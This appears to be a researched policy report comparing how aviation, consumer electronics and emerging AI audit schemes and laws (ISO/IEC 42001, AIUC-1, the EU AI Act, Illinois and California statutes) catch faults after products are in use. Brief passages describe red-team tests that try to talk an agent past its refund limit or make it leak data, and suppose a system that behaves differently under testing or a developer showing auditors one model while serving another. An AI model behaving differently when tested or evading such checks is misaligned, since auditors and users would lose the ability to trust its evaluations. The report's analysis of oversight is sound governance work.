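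The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, opened an inquiry the day after the incident. It sent the flight recorders to its laboratory and the computers to their maker, Thales, in France, where NTSB investigators watched the examination. Meanwhile, Airbus identified a concern with the design of the ELAC software that potentially affected every aircraft running it. On 28 November Airbus told operators to act, and EASA and the FAA made the instruction mandatory the same day.

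EASA attributes the weakness to a software update. Its directive prohibited version L104 and required version L103+, according to the text that later replaced it (EASA, 2026). Most of the work was therefore undoing a recent update, which ch-aviation reported took at most a few hours and could be done between flights. Some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 of the roughly 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still had to be modified (Airbus, 2025).

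The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) covers 2,007 aircraft registered in the United States, but only about 550 had a configuration that might need the repair. The FAA estimated three hours of labour for each, at a cost of $255, and had no figure for parts. Operators had to do the work before flying again, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. The FAA justified the urgency by warning that, in the worst case, a sudden movement of the controls could overload the structure and bring the aircraft down.

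The regulators acted before anyone had settled the cause. Airbus (2025) said at first that intense solar radiation could corrupt data that the flight controls need. BEA's notice does not mention radiation and states that the failure likely occurred during a switchover between ELACs. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that the plaintiffs emphasize this difference and allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring problem during switchovers. Both explanations could be true if corrupted data caused the switchover. The NTSB has not published a final finding. To issue the directive, regulators needed to know only which software version was suspected and that a safer one existed.

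Acting quickly made the first instructions less precise. Airbus revised them twice by 29 November, and EASA later issued a new directive that clarified which computers were affected and accepted further replacements. Approval before release had not kept the faulty version out of service on a large part of the fleet. The correction worked because the regulators could order operators to return to an earlier version within hours.

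### What the correction depended on

Airbus and the regulators first had to know which computer and software each aircraft carried. Aviation law requires airlines to keep such records and forbids them to fit unapproved parts, so the directives could identify the affected aircraft by model and configuration. The FAA left out one model, the A320-215, because the agency had never certified it for use in the United States.

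AI developers often lack an equivalent list. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes a large and growing number of developers around the world who modify other companies' models. Some of them unintentionally weaken the original safety features. A developer that runs its model only on its own servers knows which version every customer uses, but one that lets others download the model may not know who has it or what they have changed.

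Someone also has to discover the fault. The A320 incident was hard to overlook because 22 people were injured and the aircraft carried a flight recorder, and the law required JetBlue to report it. An investigator then had to establish whether one computer or a whole design was at fault. The NTSB neither certifies aircraft nor makes aviation rules, so it can criticise the FAA's approvals without judging its own work. It let the FAA, JetBlue and the pilots' union take part in the inquiry, while Airbus, Thales and EASA advised the French representative. These organisations know the aircraft best and have the most to lose from the findings, so it matters that none of them leads the inquiry.

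Much of this system depends on the state. Only a legislature can require every airline to report faults or give investigators the right to seize a flight recorder, and only a public authority can ground an airline's fleet against its will. Manufacturers and airlines keep the configuration and parts records themselves, but the law requires them to do so and regulators check that they comply. Accredited quality auditors can identify a supplier that keeps sloppy records, but they did not have a decisive role in correcting the A320.

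A private certifier could reproduce part of this by contract. LungFlag's certifier could require the developer to record every hospital that uses the program and the version it runs, and to keep the previous version ready. It could suspend the certificate if the developer refused. But it could not make a rival developer disclose the same fault in its own program.

### Machine learning in aircraft

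For now, aviation regulators keep AI from changing in service. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train beforehand and which then stays fixed, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in use. A program trained on stored images to recognise runways is learned AI, but it would be learning AI if it adjusted itself after every landing.

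The FAA expects its general safety rules to suit learned AI, since they require only that a system does its job and that any harm from its failures is acceptable. Its detailed software guidance is inadequate, however, because engineers can't trace a neural network back to the aircraft's requirements as they can with ordinary code. The network's behaviour depends on thousands of numbers set during training. The FAA therefore expects new methods, including extensive stress tests, and wants developers to gain experience with less critical functions first.

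A developer may use data from flights to train a better version of a model, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. This limits how often updates can reach aircraft, so a model may keep making a known mistake while its replacement awaits approval. AI that learns in service may change on every flight, so nobody can approve each version in advance. The FAA treats such systems as a subject for research and suggests they may need new rules, such as active monitoring or recurrent certification.

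EASA has gone further towards a formal ban on learning in service. It proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, partly to implement the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA said that learning during operations "is not permitted in certified environments". Developers would have to train models offline and introduce updates through a documented change process. These rules are not yet in force. Comments closed in March 2026, and a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In June, EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present. Reinforcement learning need not continue in service, because a developer can finish the training in a simulator and then freeze the model.

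Engineers also lack an agreed method for showing that a learned model is safe enough. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is writing one, and its *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes a cautious first edition. The draft covers only models trained offline on labelled examples, and it excludes functions at the two highest of aviation's five levels of criticality, where a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. It would not cover a computer like the ELAC, because the FAA believes a malfunction could bring down an aircraft. The committee had hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

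A runway detector whose model no longer changes can still encounter snow that was missing from its training images, and pilots may trust it too much. EASA (2026) recognises both problems and advises other authorities to ask how an applicant will detect data drift, misuse and declining performance after deployment. It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The first edition of the joint standard omits human factors, and the committee's separate report on them is also still a draft.

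## How consumer electronics certification deals with products that fail after sale

A company can sell a million phone chargers through shops and websites without learning who owns them, and nobody else keeps a record. Airlines, by contrast, must record which computer each aircraft carries. Consumer electronics also get less checking before sale than aircraft or most medical devices, and private companies do much of that checking.

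### Private marks, self-declaration and radio approval

No general US law requires a phone charger to have safety certification. Makers often get it anyway, because large retailers and insurers ask for it and local electrical codes require it. The best-known certification is the UL mark, issued by the testing company UL Solutions. The maker sends samples, and UL's engineers test them against a published standard, for example by overloading a charger to see whether its casing catches fire. If the samples pass, UL writes a detailed description of the product that lists its safety-critical parts. The maker may then put the mark on every unit that matches the description.

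UL's inspectors keep visiting the factory after certification, usually several times a year and without notice. They compare units on the production line with the description of the certified product and may send some back to the laboratory. If the maker has replaced an approved capacitor with a cheaper one, an inspector can spot the new part number and stop the maker from using the UL mark until the problem is resolved. These inspections require the maker to show UL its confidential designs. Brundage and many co-authors, one of whom works at UL Solutions, cite product testing laboratories as evidence that AI companies could share secrets with auditors under similar controls.

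Inspectors who visit a factory can't find a hazard that the standard omits, because a dangerous product may still match its description. They can also miss a change in material, because plastic that resists fire can look just like plastic that burns. In 2016, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced that the Chinese manufacturer Gree had sold dehumidifiers with the UL mark while knowing that they did not meet UL's flammability standard.

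In the EU, the maker of a phone charger assesses its own product. It compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the charger meets EU law and applies the CE mark. ISO/IEC calls this a first-party assessment. The CE mark also appears on breast implants, which are certified by a third party called a notified body. On a medical device, a four-digit number beside the mark identifies the notified body, while an ordinary charger has no such number.

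The outside check comes after products go on sale, when national authorities buy some, test them and order dangerous ones off the market. They also warn other countries through the EU's Safety Gate alert system. An authority that buys a charger in a shop gets the same product as customers, so it can find a part that the maker changed after writing the technical file. But authorities can test only a tiny fraction of the products on sale, and they too usually test against existing standards.

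In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires certification for phones, routers and most other devices that transmit radio signals. Private certifiers issue these approvals on its behalf after reviewing measurements from an accredited laboratory. They must later retest a share of the products they approved, at least 5% under FCC guidance. If a sample fails, the certifier must tell the maker and the FCC, which can revoke the approval.

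Retesting can reveal a new antenna or amplifier that makes a router transmit too strongly. It would miss a battery that catches fire, because the FCC's tests cover radio emissions and people's exposure to them. At a rate of 5%, most models will never be retested. A product that behaves differently during testing could pass any of these checks.

### Reporting and recall

US law requires makers, importers, distributors and retailers to report a dangerous product to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. A company must report within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a defect could create a substantial hazard, or that the product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. If the company is unsure, it may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. The law does not require it to send a copy of the report to the certifier.

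Most recalls are formally voluntary. Under the CPSC's Fast Track programme, a company that starts a recall within 20 working days avoids a formal preliminary finding that its product is hazardous. This gets products out of homes sooner, but it also means the public record may never show exactly what was wrong. If a company refuses, the CPSC usually has to hold a hearing before it can order a recall.

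A company can defeat this system by delaying its reports, as Gree did when its dehumidifiers were catching fire. In 2016, Gree agreed to pay a civil penalty of $15.45 million for telling the CPSC late. In 2023, a jury convicted two executives of its American affiliates of failing to report. They were the first individuals criminally convicted of violating the reporting duty, which Congress had created about half a century earlier.

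Since December 2024, the EU's General Product Safety Regulation has required makers to report accidents that cause death or serious harm "without undue delay", but it sets no limit in hours.

Even a prompt recall reaches few owners if nobody knows who they are. At a 2017 workshop on recalls, the CPSC said that consumers had returned, repaired or discarded only about 6% of the recalled products they had. An expensive phone is easier to trace because it regularly connects to its maker's servers and its owner's mobile network.

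### The Samsung Galaxy Note 7

Samsung put the Galaxy Note 7 on sale on 19 August 2016. American mobile operators required phones to pass a battery certification run by CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group. The certification used IEEE 1725, a standard that covers the battery pack's construction, the charging and discharging controls, and the phone as a whole, according to Electronic Design's *Samsung tested batteries in house, Note 7 banned from U.S. commercial aircraft* (2016).

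CTIA, the trade group that issued the certificate, relied on test results from Samsung's own laboratory, one of 28 it had authorised to do the tests. IBTimes UK's *Samsung tested Galaxy Note 7 batteries in its own lab* reports that Samsung had used the laboratory since 2009 and was the only maker to test its own batteries for the scheme. 9to5Google's *Samsung used its own lab, not an independent CTIA one* reports CTIA's reply that it audited the laboratories. Such audits can show that a laboratory has competent staff and suitable equipment, but they do not make it independent.

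Within two weeks of the launch, phones were catching fire. International Business Times' *Samsung Battery Update* reports that on 2 September Samsung offered to exchange 2.5 million of them, without first arranging a formal recall with the CPSC. The formal recall followed on 15 September and covered about a million phones in the United States. By then, Samsung had received 92 American reports of overheating batteries, including 26 of burns.

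Samsung blamed the batteries from one supplier and gave customers replacement phones with batteries from another. On 5 October, a replacement began to smoke on a Southwest Airlines plane during boarding in Louisville, Kentucky. More replacements burned over the next few days. Fortune (2016) reports that Samsung ended production on 11 October. Two days later, the CPSC extended the recall to all 1.9 million phones sold in the US. The US government then banned the Note 7 from aircraft.

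Samsung presented its findings in January 2017, together with UL and the engineering firm Exponent. Its staff had charged and discharged about 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries until they reproduced the fires. The two suppliers' batteries had different faults, either of which could cause a short circuit. The first supplier's casing left too little room at one corner, which bent the electrodes. In the second supplier's battery, welding had left sharp points of metal that could pierce the layer between the electrodes, and some cells lacked a strip of insulating tape.

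HotHardware's *Samsung Tested Galaxy Note 7 Batteries In-House While Competitors Used Third-Party Labs* faults Samsung's laboratory for missing the problem in both the original phones and the replacements. An independent laboratory might have missed it too. Early American reports suggest roughly one phone in 10,000 overheated within its first weeks. A laboratory that used 100 phones normally for the same period would have had about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. It would have needed about 30,000 phones for a 95% chance.

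Certification tests are harsher than normal use, so they can expose some weaknesses with fewer samples. An engineer who opened the first battery might also have noticed the cramped corner. The welding fault was harder to catch because it varied from cell to cell, so testing a good cell would reveal little about a bad one made a week later. Finding it required checks during mass production.

Samsung introduced an eight-point battery check that included X-rays, taking batteries apart and a test that simulated two weeks of use in five days. It had also promised "significant changes" to its certification process, according to HotHardware. At the CPSC's urging, Samsung and the wireless industry agreed to re-examine the battery standard, and IEEE published a revised edition in 2021.

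The recall worked unusually well, recovering about 96% of the phones by January 2017. Samsung sent out software that first limited how far the phones could charge and later stopped them from charging at all. Few charger makers could do anything similar. The American operator Verizon initially refused to distribute the final update because it could leave customers without a phone in an emergency. An AI developer that can switch off its system remotely faces the same problem if a hospital depends on that system.

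### Hoverboards and e-bike batteries

The Note 7 failed despite being certified, but one failure doesn't settle whether certification reduces harm overall. Two other battery products offer some evidence.

Hoverboards, which are self-balancing two-wheeled boards, were a popular gift at the end of 2015, but no safety standard covered the whole device. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) received reports of 52 hoverboard fires between 1 December 2015 and 17 February 2016. The certifier UL quickly published UL 2272, a standard for testing the battery, charger and electric drive together. On 18 February the CPSC warned makers and sellers that it would treat boards that didn't meet the standard as defective, which made the voluntary standard close to compulsory. In July, ten companies recalled about 501,000 boards.

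It is hard to say how much the standard itself achieved, because Amazon and other retailers had stopped selling many models, customs officers seized shipments and the craze faded. Old hoverboards stayed in people's homes. In March 2017, a fire that the CPSC traced to a hoverboard killed two girls in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania.

UL 2272 also excludes rider safety from its scope. In 2023, the importer of the Hover-1 Superfly recalled about 93,000 boards because a software fault could keep them moving when the rider was not steering them. The remedy was a software update. A board with this fault could still meet every requirement of UL 2272.

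In New York City, delivery riders took up e-bikes during the pandemic, and battery fires rose from 44 in 2020 to 104 in 2021, the local news site THE CITY (2022) reported. Since 16 September 2023, businesses may sell, lease or rent e-bikes, e-scooters and their batteries only if an accredited laboratory has certified them, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *City Reminds Retailers and Consumers to Only Purchase Certified Lithium-Ion Batteries* (2023). E-bikes must meet UL 2849, e-scooters UL 2272 and batteries UL 2271. A year later, the city gained the power to close shops that repeatedly break the rules, according to New York City Council's *Strengthened Regulations Now Allow City to Shut Down Repeat Violators* (2024).

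All the counts below originate with the city's fire department, the FDNY. The 2022 counts come from Carey at FireRescue1, and the 2023 and 2024 counts come from FDNY (2025). The last two rows are based on an interview with the department's leaders in *FDNY grapples with lithium-ion danger, EMS shortages and a building collapse* (Hanssen, Webb and Shwe, 2026).

| Period | Battery fires | Inside buildings | Outside buildings | Deaths |
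|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 220 | not given | not given | 6 |
| 2023 (law from 16 September) | 268 | 178 | 90 | 18 |
| 2024 | 277 | 144 | 133 | 6 |
| 2025, to mid-November | 256 | 149 | 107 | 1 |
| 2026, to mid-November | 423 | 161 | 262 | 9, probably 15 |

The official count of nine deaths for 2026 seems to omit a fire on 5 November that killed six people in Sunset Park, Brooklyn. *Lithium-ion battery caused Bronx fire that killed 11-year-old, FDNY says* (Gonella, 2026) reports that the FDNY had counted six deaths by 28 October. Three more victims of the Bronx fire described in that article died later, bringing the total to nine. BKReader's *NYC Council Seeks Answers as Lithium-Ion Battery Fires Increase* reports that investigators have since attributed the Sunset Park fire to a battery too.

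Until this year, the law looked like a success. UL Standards & Engagement's *Deaths From E-Bike Fires Declining in New York City* (2024) linked the fall in deaths to the law, though the organization publishes the standards and so has an interest in that conclusion. The FDNY credited inspections, public outreach and a $1 million advertising campaign that urged people to keep batteries outdoors.

The 2024 figures fit the FDNY's explanation better. Safer batteries should have reduced the total number of fires, but the total rose slightly. Fires inside buildings fell by 34 and fires outside rose by 43, as one would expect if people had moved their batteries outdoors. Moving batteries outdoors saves lives whether or not they are certified. According to The Riverdale Press' *Sanchez and city council hold hearing on lithium ion-battery safety* (2026), the city also ran a one-year battery trade-in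 programme in 2025, which may also explain why only one person died that year.

Yearly deaths are a poor measure because a few fires account for most of them. Ten of the probable 15 victims in 2026 died in two fires eight days apart. Where a battery is kept, which a laboratory cannot control, can matter more than how well it was made. In the Bronx fire, an e-bike near the entrance blocked the way out. *FDNY reports NYC’s first Li-ion battery fire death of 2026* (Mixson, 2026) describes a death in Queens in which the battery was charging between the victim's bedroom and the front door.

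Of the 167 additional fires in 2026, 155 were outside buildings. Daniel Flynn, the FDNY's first deputy commissioner, attributes the rise partly to better reporting and partly to people throwing batteries in the garbage. *Everyone Should Be Furious* (Lebowitz, 2026) counts 87 fires in garbage trucks by mid-October and quotes two entrepreneurs who blame ageing batteries. Both sell products meant to make batteries safer, but a retired head of the FDNY's battery task force also stresses age and careless disposal.

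If the ageing explanation is right, the figures could mean two things. Batteries sold before September 2023 may be reaching the end of their lives, in which case fires should decline as certified batteries replace them. Or certified batteries may also become dangerous after a few years of daily charging, and tests on new ones give too little warning. The fire counts don't record which batteries were certified, so they can't show which explanation is correct. The law also didn't remove uncertified batteries from shops. *Battery found at deadly Sunset Park fire days after similar blaze* (Khalifeh, 2026) reports that city inspectors visited more than 200 shops in August and September 2026 and issued more than 130 violations, some for missing safety information.

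London is a rough comparison for New York. London Fire Brigade (2026), which is still calling for stricter product rules, recorded 179 e-bike and e-scooter fires in 2023 and 206 in 2025, an increase of 15%. New York's battery fires rose by 9% over the same two years, from 268 to 292. The difference is small and disappeared when New York's fires jumped in 2026, and the two cities count different things.

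Certification may still have prevented fires. The number of e-bikes may have grown faster than the number of fires, and a consultant quoted by Khalifeh considers properly certified batteries much safer. Testing whether certification prevented fires would require the FDNY to identify the make and certificate of burned batteries where possible, and someone to estimate how many of each kind are in use.

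### Security flaws and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

A connected doorbell can become dangerous without wearing out if a criminal finds an old flaw in its software. The maker then has to patch the software to keep the product safe, and a certificate that covers one exact version is out of date after the first patch. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, describes this problem in cybersecurity, where more detailed certificates tend to go out of date sooner.

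The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 gives manufacturers duties that continue after sale, and these duties take effect in stages. The Act covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network, but not medical devices like LungFlag, which have their own rules.

The reporting duty took effect first, on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The notices go through a shared platform to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, such as a break-in at the maker that lets attackers insert malicious code into an update, but the final report is due within a month of the fuller notice.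 The duty also covers products that were already on the market.

Most of the other duties are due to apply from 11 December 2027. Until then, the act requires makers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but not to fix them. After that date, makers will have to fix security flaws throughout a stated support period and normally provide the updates free of charge. The period must last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time, and buyers must be able to see the end date before they pay.

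Makers of most products will assess their own products, as they do for other CE marks. Firewalls and some other products that protect whole networks will need an outside assessment. A notified body that examines a product's design must also periodically audit how the maker handles vulnerabilities. Those audits can show that the maker receives warnings, ranks them and releases fixes, but not that no serious flaw remains. They also do not help owners of products that still work but no longer get updates, such as a ten-year-old camera.

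The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty also applies only when someone attacks the product. If someone uses a hidden audio command to make a smart speaker unlock a front door, the manufacturer has to report the flaw once it learns of the attack. If the speaker's language model gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine for a child, and nobody has tampered with it, the Act requires no report. General product safety law might require one, but normally only after the child has been seriously harmed or the manufacturer has concluded that the speaker is dangerous.

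## What AI certificates and audit laws cover today

Companies can already have outsiders certify some of their AI, though no AI product carries a mark as familiar as UL's on a phone charger. From 2028, Illinois law will also require the largest AI developers to admit auditors. These schemes differ most in what the outsiders examine. Some certifiers test an AI system, while others review how a company manages its AI work, much as accredited auditors visit aircraft suppliers without testing their pumps. Auditors under the new American state laws check whether a company complies with those laws. EY, a consultancy that sells this kind of work, also distinguishes governance assessments from conformity assessments.

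| Scheme | What the outsider examines | How often | What it shows about behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A company's management of its AI | Every three years, with yearly audits in between | That the company has a procedure for monitoring, not that the system works well |
| AIUC-1 certificate | An AI agent and its owner's controls | Every year, with new tests each quarter | How the agent responded to recent tests |
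| EU AI Act certificate | A high-risk system and its maker's quality system | At least every four or five years | How the assessed version performed, under stated conditions |
| Illinois SB 315 audit | A large developer's compliance with the law | Every year from 2028 | Whether the developer kept its own promises about risk |
| California "covered AI audit" | Controls needed to comply with state law | Whenever another law or a customer asks for one | Whether those controls exist and work |

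### Certificates for a company's management

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI. To be certified, a company must decide who is responsible for its AI systems, assess their risks and possible effects on people, and choose measures to limit the harm. The standard lists 38 measures, called controls, and the company must justify leaving any out. The company must also check whether its measures work and correct those that don't. The standard sets no minimum accuracy for any system.

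If LungFlag's developer applies for a certificate, the certifier's auditors read its procedures, interview staff and check a sample of records. If the developer's plan calls for comparing the program's flags with later diagnoses twice a year, the auditors can ask for the latest comparison. If it shows the detection rate has fallen to 87%, they check whether staff followed the procedure for such a fall. The developer itself decides whether 87% is good enough for patients, within the limits of medical device law.

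The certificate normally lasts three years, with an audit at least once a year. A company can limit it to one department or group of products, so a buyer has to check what it covers. A company can replace a model without losing the certificate if it follows its own procedure for the change. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, obtained a certificate in January 2025 from the American assessment firm Schellman and did not need a new one for each model it released afterwards.

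### Certificates for agents and products

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, systems that take actions as well as answer questions. The shop chatbot became an agent when it gained the power to issue refunds. The standard comes from AIUC, a young company that also sells insurance for AI agents and so has its own reasons to learn how often they fail. The standard covers privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An auditor reviews the policies and technical safeguards of the company seeking certification, and testers try to make its agent leak customers' data, invent facts or misuse its tools. The certificate lasts a year, but the tests are due every quarter.

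Quarterly tests shorten the time a fault can go unnoticed but don't eliminate it. If the shop updates its chatbot every week, it will release about 13 versions between tests. If a fault appears at a random moment, the next test will be six or seven weeks away on average, compared with 26 weeks if the tests were yearly. The testers will find the fault only if they look for that kind of fault.

In 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, began offering AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2 examinations. A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion on a company's controls over security and customer data. The more demanding version tests whether the controls worked throughout a period of several months. For the shop, a SOC 2 examination could show that only two managers were able to change the chatbot's refund limit. The AIUC-1 testers would try to talk the chatbot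 into ignoring the limit. Neither the examination nor the AIUC-1 tests would count the refunds the chatbot wrongly paid to real customers.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), Schellman's chief executive, calls the pairing a promising step but adds that better methods cannot guarantee a credible assessment if assessors lack expertise or independence. Her firm sells such assessments, so it would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them.

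The testing companies that certify household products are also moving into AI. UL Solutions began certifying products with built-in AI around the end of 2025. It uses UL 3115, an "outline of investigation", a document UL writes itself when no consensus standard exists yet. The certificate therefore means that a product meets UL's own requirements, whereas the mark on a charger is based on a standard that manufacturers, regulators and others have debated for years.

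TÜV Austria's Trusted AI scheme is based on requirements it developed with Johannes Kepler University Linz and published in 2021. The scheme began with low-risk programs that learn from labelled examples. The developer must define exactly where its program is meant to work, such as on X-rays of adults from three scanner models. It must also show that the test data are a fair sample of that setting and were not used in training. This supports a fairly strong prediction about accuracy as long as the setting stays the same. If a hospital buys a fourth type of scanner, the prediction doesn't cover images from that scanner.

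### Which systems need a notified body in the EU

These certificates are voluntary. The EU's AI Act will make outside assessment compulsory for only some of the systems it classes as high-risk. The high-risk class includes products, or their safety components, that already need outside assessment under certain EU product laws, such as many medical devices and lifts. It also includes systems for listed uses, which include hiring, credit, education, policing and biometrics.

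LungFlag belongs to the first group. The notified body that examines it as a medical device will check it against the AI Act's requirements in the same procedure. A program that ranks job applicants belongs to the second group, and its developer will assess it without an outside assessor, even though a fault could keep thousands of people from getting a job. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception among the listed uses. A developer may assess these systems itself only if it has fully applied standards or specifications that the EU recognises for this purpose. Otherwise it needs a notified body.

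Lawmakers described the limit on outside assessment as suitable "at least in an initial phase". The act lets the European Commission later extend assessment by notified bodies to the other listed uses. It doesn't require a certificate for a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, unless a company builds the model into a high-risk system that requires a certificate.

When a notified body is involved, it examines the technical file and can ask for more evidence or run its own tests. It also audits the maker's quality system periodically. A certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for the listed uses. The notified body can renew it after a new assessment, or suspend or withdraw it if the system stops meeting the requirements. A "substantial modification" also requires a new assessment.

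Nobody needs one of these certificates yet. The EU had planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from August 2026, but this year it postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had argued that companies could not prepare properly because the technical standards were late. For now, LungFlag needs a notified body only because of medical device law. The Commission's proposed revision of that law would also remove medical devices from the group directly subject to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, so the assessment may never take quite the form the act describes.

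### Audits under Illinois and California law

Illinois has gone furthest among the American states. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year.

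The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which compares the two states' bills, the auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also list the auditors' methods and conflicts of interest. State officials can read the report, and the public gets a summary.

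Suppose a developer's framework promises that specialists will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and that a senior manager will approve the release. An auditor can check the test reports and the manager's signature for every model released that year. Releasing a model without the tests would be a deviation. But if the specialists ran the promised tests and missed something, the developer may still have complied fully. A developer that promises less can also comply more easily, although the law specifies which subjects a framework must cover.

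A year earlier, California nearly adopted a similar duty in its frontier AI law, SB 53, but lawmakers removed the draft's requirement for yearly independent audits before passing it. In September 2026, the state enacted two laws about auditors instead. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) calls these "new audit requirements", which could mislead a developer. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that nothing in SB 813 requires anyone to undergo an audit before developing or operating an AI system.

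SB 813 instead creates a state designation for auditors, called independent verification organizations. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing them and procedures for suspending them. The organizations must show they can assess the risks of a system "in operation" and explain how they measure those risks. Each must then report yearly on its methods, governance and funding, but the report need not contain findings about any AI system.

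AB 1405 adds a public register, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Both laws define this as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer followed the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish would count. A test of how many collapsed lungs LungFlag detects probably would not, unless a California law required a control that depended on the result. An unregistered laboratory could therefore keep selling such tests.

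A covered audit's report is more useful than the narrow definition might suggest. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the auditor must describe the scope and results, propose remedies for deficiencies where appropriate, and disclose anything within the scope that it failed to assess. It must also list material gaps in the evidence or access it received. A developer that refused to show its incident log could not easily hide that from a reader of the full report. But the auditor only has to give the report to the company it audited. The signed statement at the end confirms that the audit followed the law, not that the AI system is safe.

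AB 1405 sets no interval for repeating an audit and no date on which the findings expire. Those details will have to come from the laws that require audits. One such law, SB 1119, requires operators of companion chatbots to undergo independent child safety audits, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). As the Assembly committee described the bill in July, it required yearly audits and directed the Attorney General to set professional standards for the auditors.

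WilmerHale counts California as the third state with a law on independent verification, after Connecticut and Virginia. Connecticut has set up a pilot programme. Virginia's law only calls for a legislative commission to study independent verification and recommend a licensing system, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### The White House accord

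*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes its four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring of those controls, external audits, and board oversight of the whole arrangement. If an auditor finds a risk, Desai explains, an internal team is supposed to deal with it while an independent board committee follows the response.

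The safety accord that Trump and AI CEOs signed is only "morally binding", so a company that skips the audit breaks no law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads its terms as telling companies to police themselves. Congress could turn those terms into law. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

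Desai mainly objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One lab could hire experienced testers and give them broad access, while another could hire the consultants who designed its safeguards and ask them about only two. Both could report that they had kept their promise, though in ISO/IEC's terms the second lab might have bought little more than a first-party assessment. The labs' first contracts with auditors, due by the end of December, may show how they fill these gaps.

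### Certifying the process or the product

Most of these schemes examine what companies do rather than what their AI systems do, and there is a good practical argument for this. If a thorough assessment of a model took three months and the developer replaced the model every two, each certificate would be issued after the model had been replaced. A procedure for testing new models and investigating complaints can stay in place across releases, so an auditor who checks it once a year learns something about every model it covered. Management certificates can also cover problems that no test anticipated, because users may report them to a company with a working complaints procedure.

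Critics answer that a well-run procedure doesn't help the people harmed by the product it produces. A developer could assess the risks of its hiring program, test it for bias against women, document everything and appoint a responsible manager. If nobody thought of applicants who had taken years off to care for a relative, the program could still reject them unfairly. Auditors could do their job correctly, find every document in order and still miss the problem.

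The PIP case supports the same conclusion, although it was a fraud. PIP showed its certifier paperwork for one gel and used another. An AI developer could likewise show auditors a careful evaluation of one model and serve customers another. To catch this, someone has to compare the records with the product, which a management audit may not require.

Some AI companies now want outsiders to examine the models themselves. The Assembly committee quotes a June 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compares advanced models with aircraft. He wants qualified third parties to test powerful models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other risks worse. If a model fails, he wants authorities to block or reverse its release. His proposal is close to regulatory approval, with outsiders supplying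 the evidence, and would go well beyond Illinois's audits.

A federal discussion draft from the same month, the Great American AI Act, is somewhere in between. Licensed auditors would visit large developers twice a year to verify compliance, as in Illinois. The auditors would also judge whether a developer's framework and its measures against risk are adequate, so they could object to commitments that are too weak as well as broken ones.

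An early version of California's SB 813 was much closer to product certification than the final version. In the early text, preserved by CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies approved by the Attorney General would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn the certificate from any that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise.

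That presumption applied only if the model was certified at the time of the injury, so a certificate issued before release would not have counted if it had since been withdrawn. This gave developers a reason both to keep their models up to standard and to hide problems from the certifier, since losing the certificate would have meant losing protection in court. The final law makes an audit only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. A judge or jury can ask what the auditor examined and whether the system had changed since the audit.

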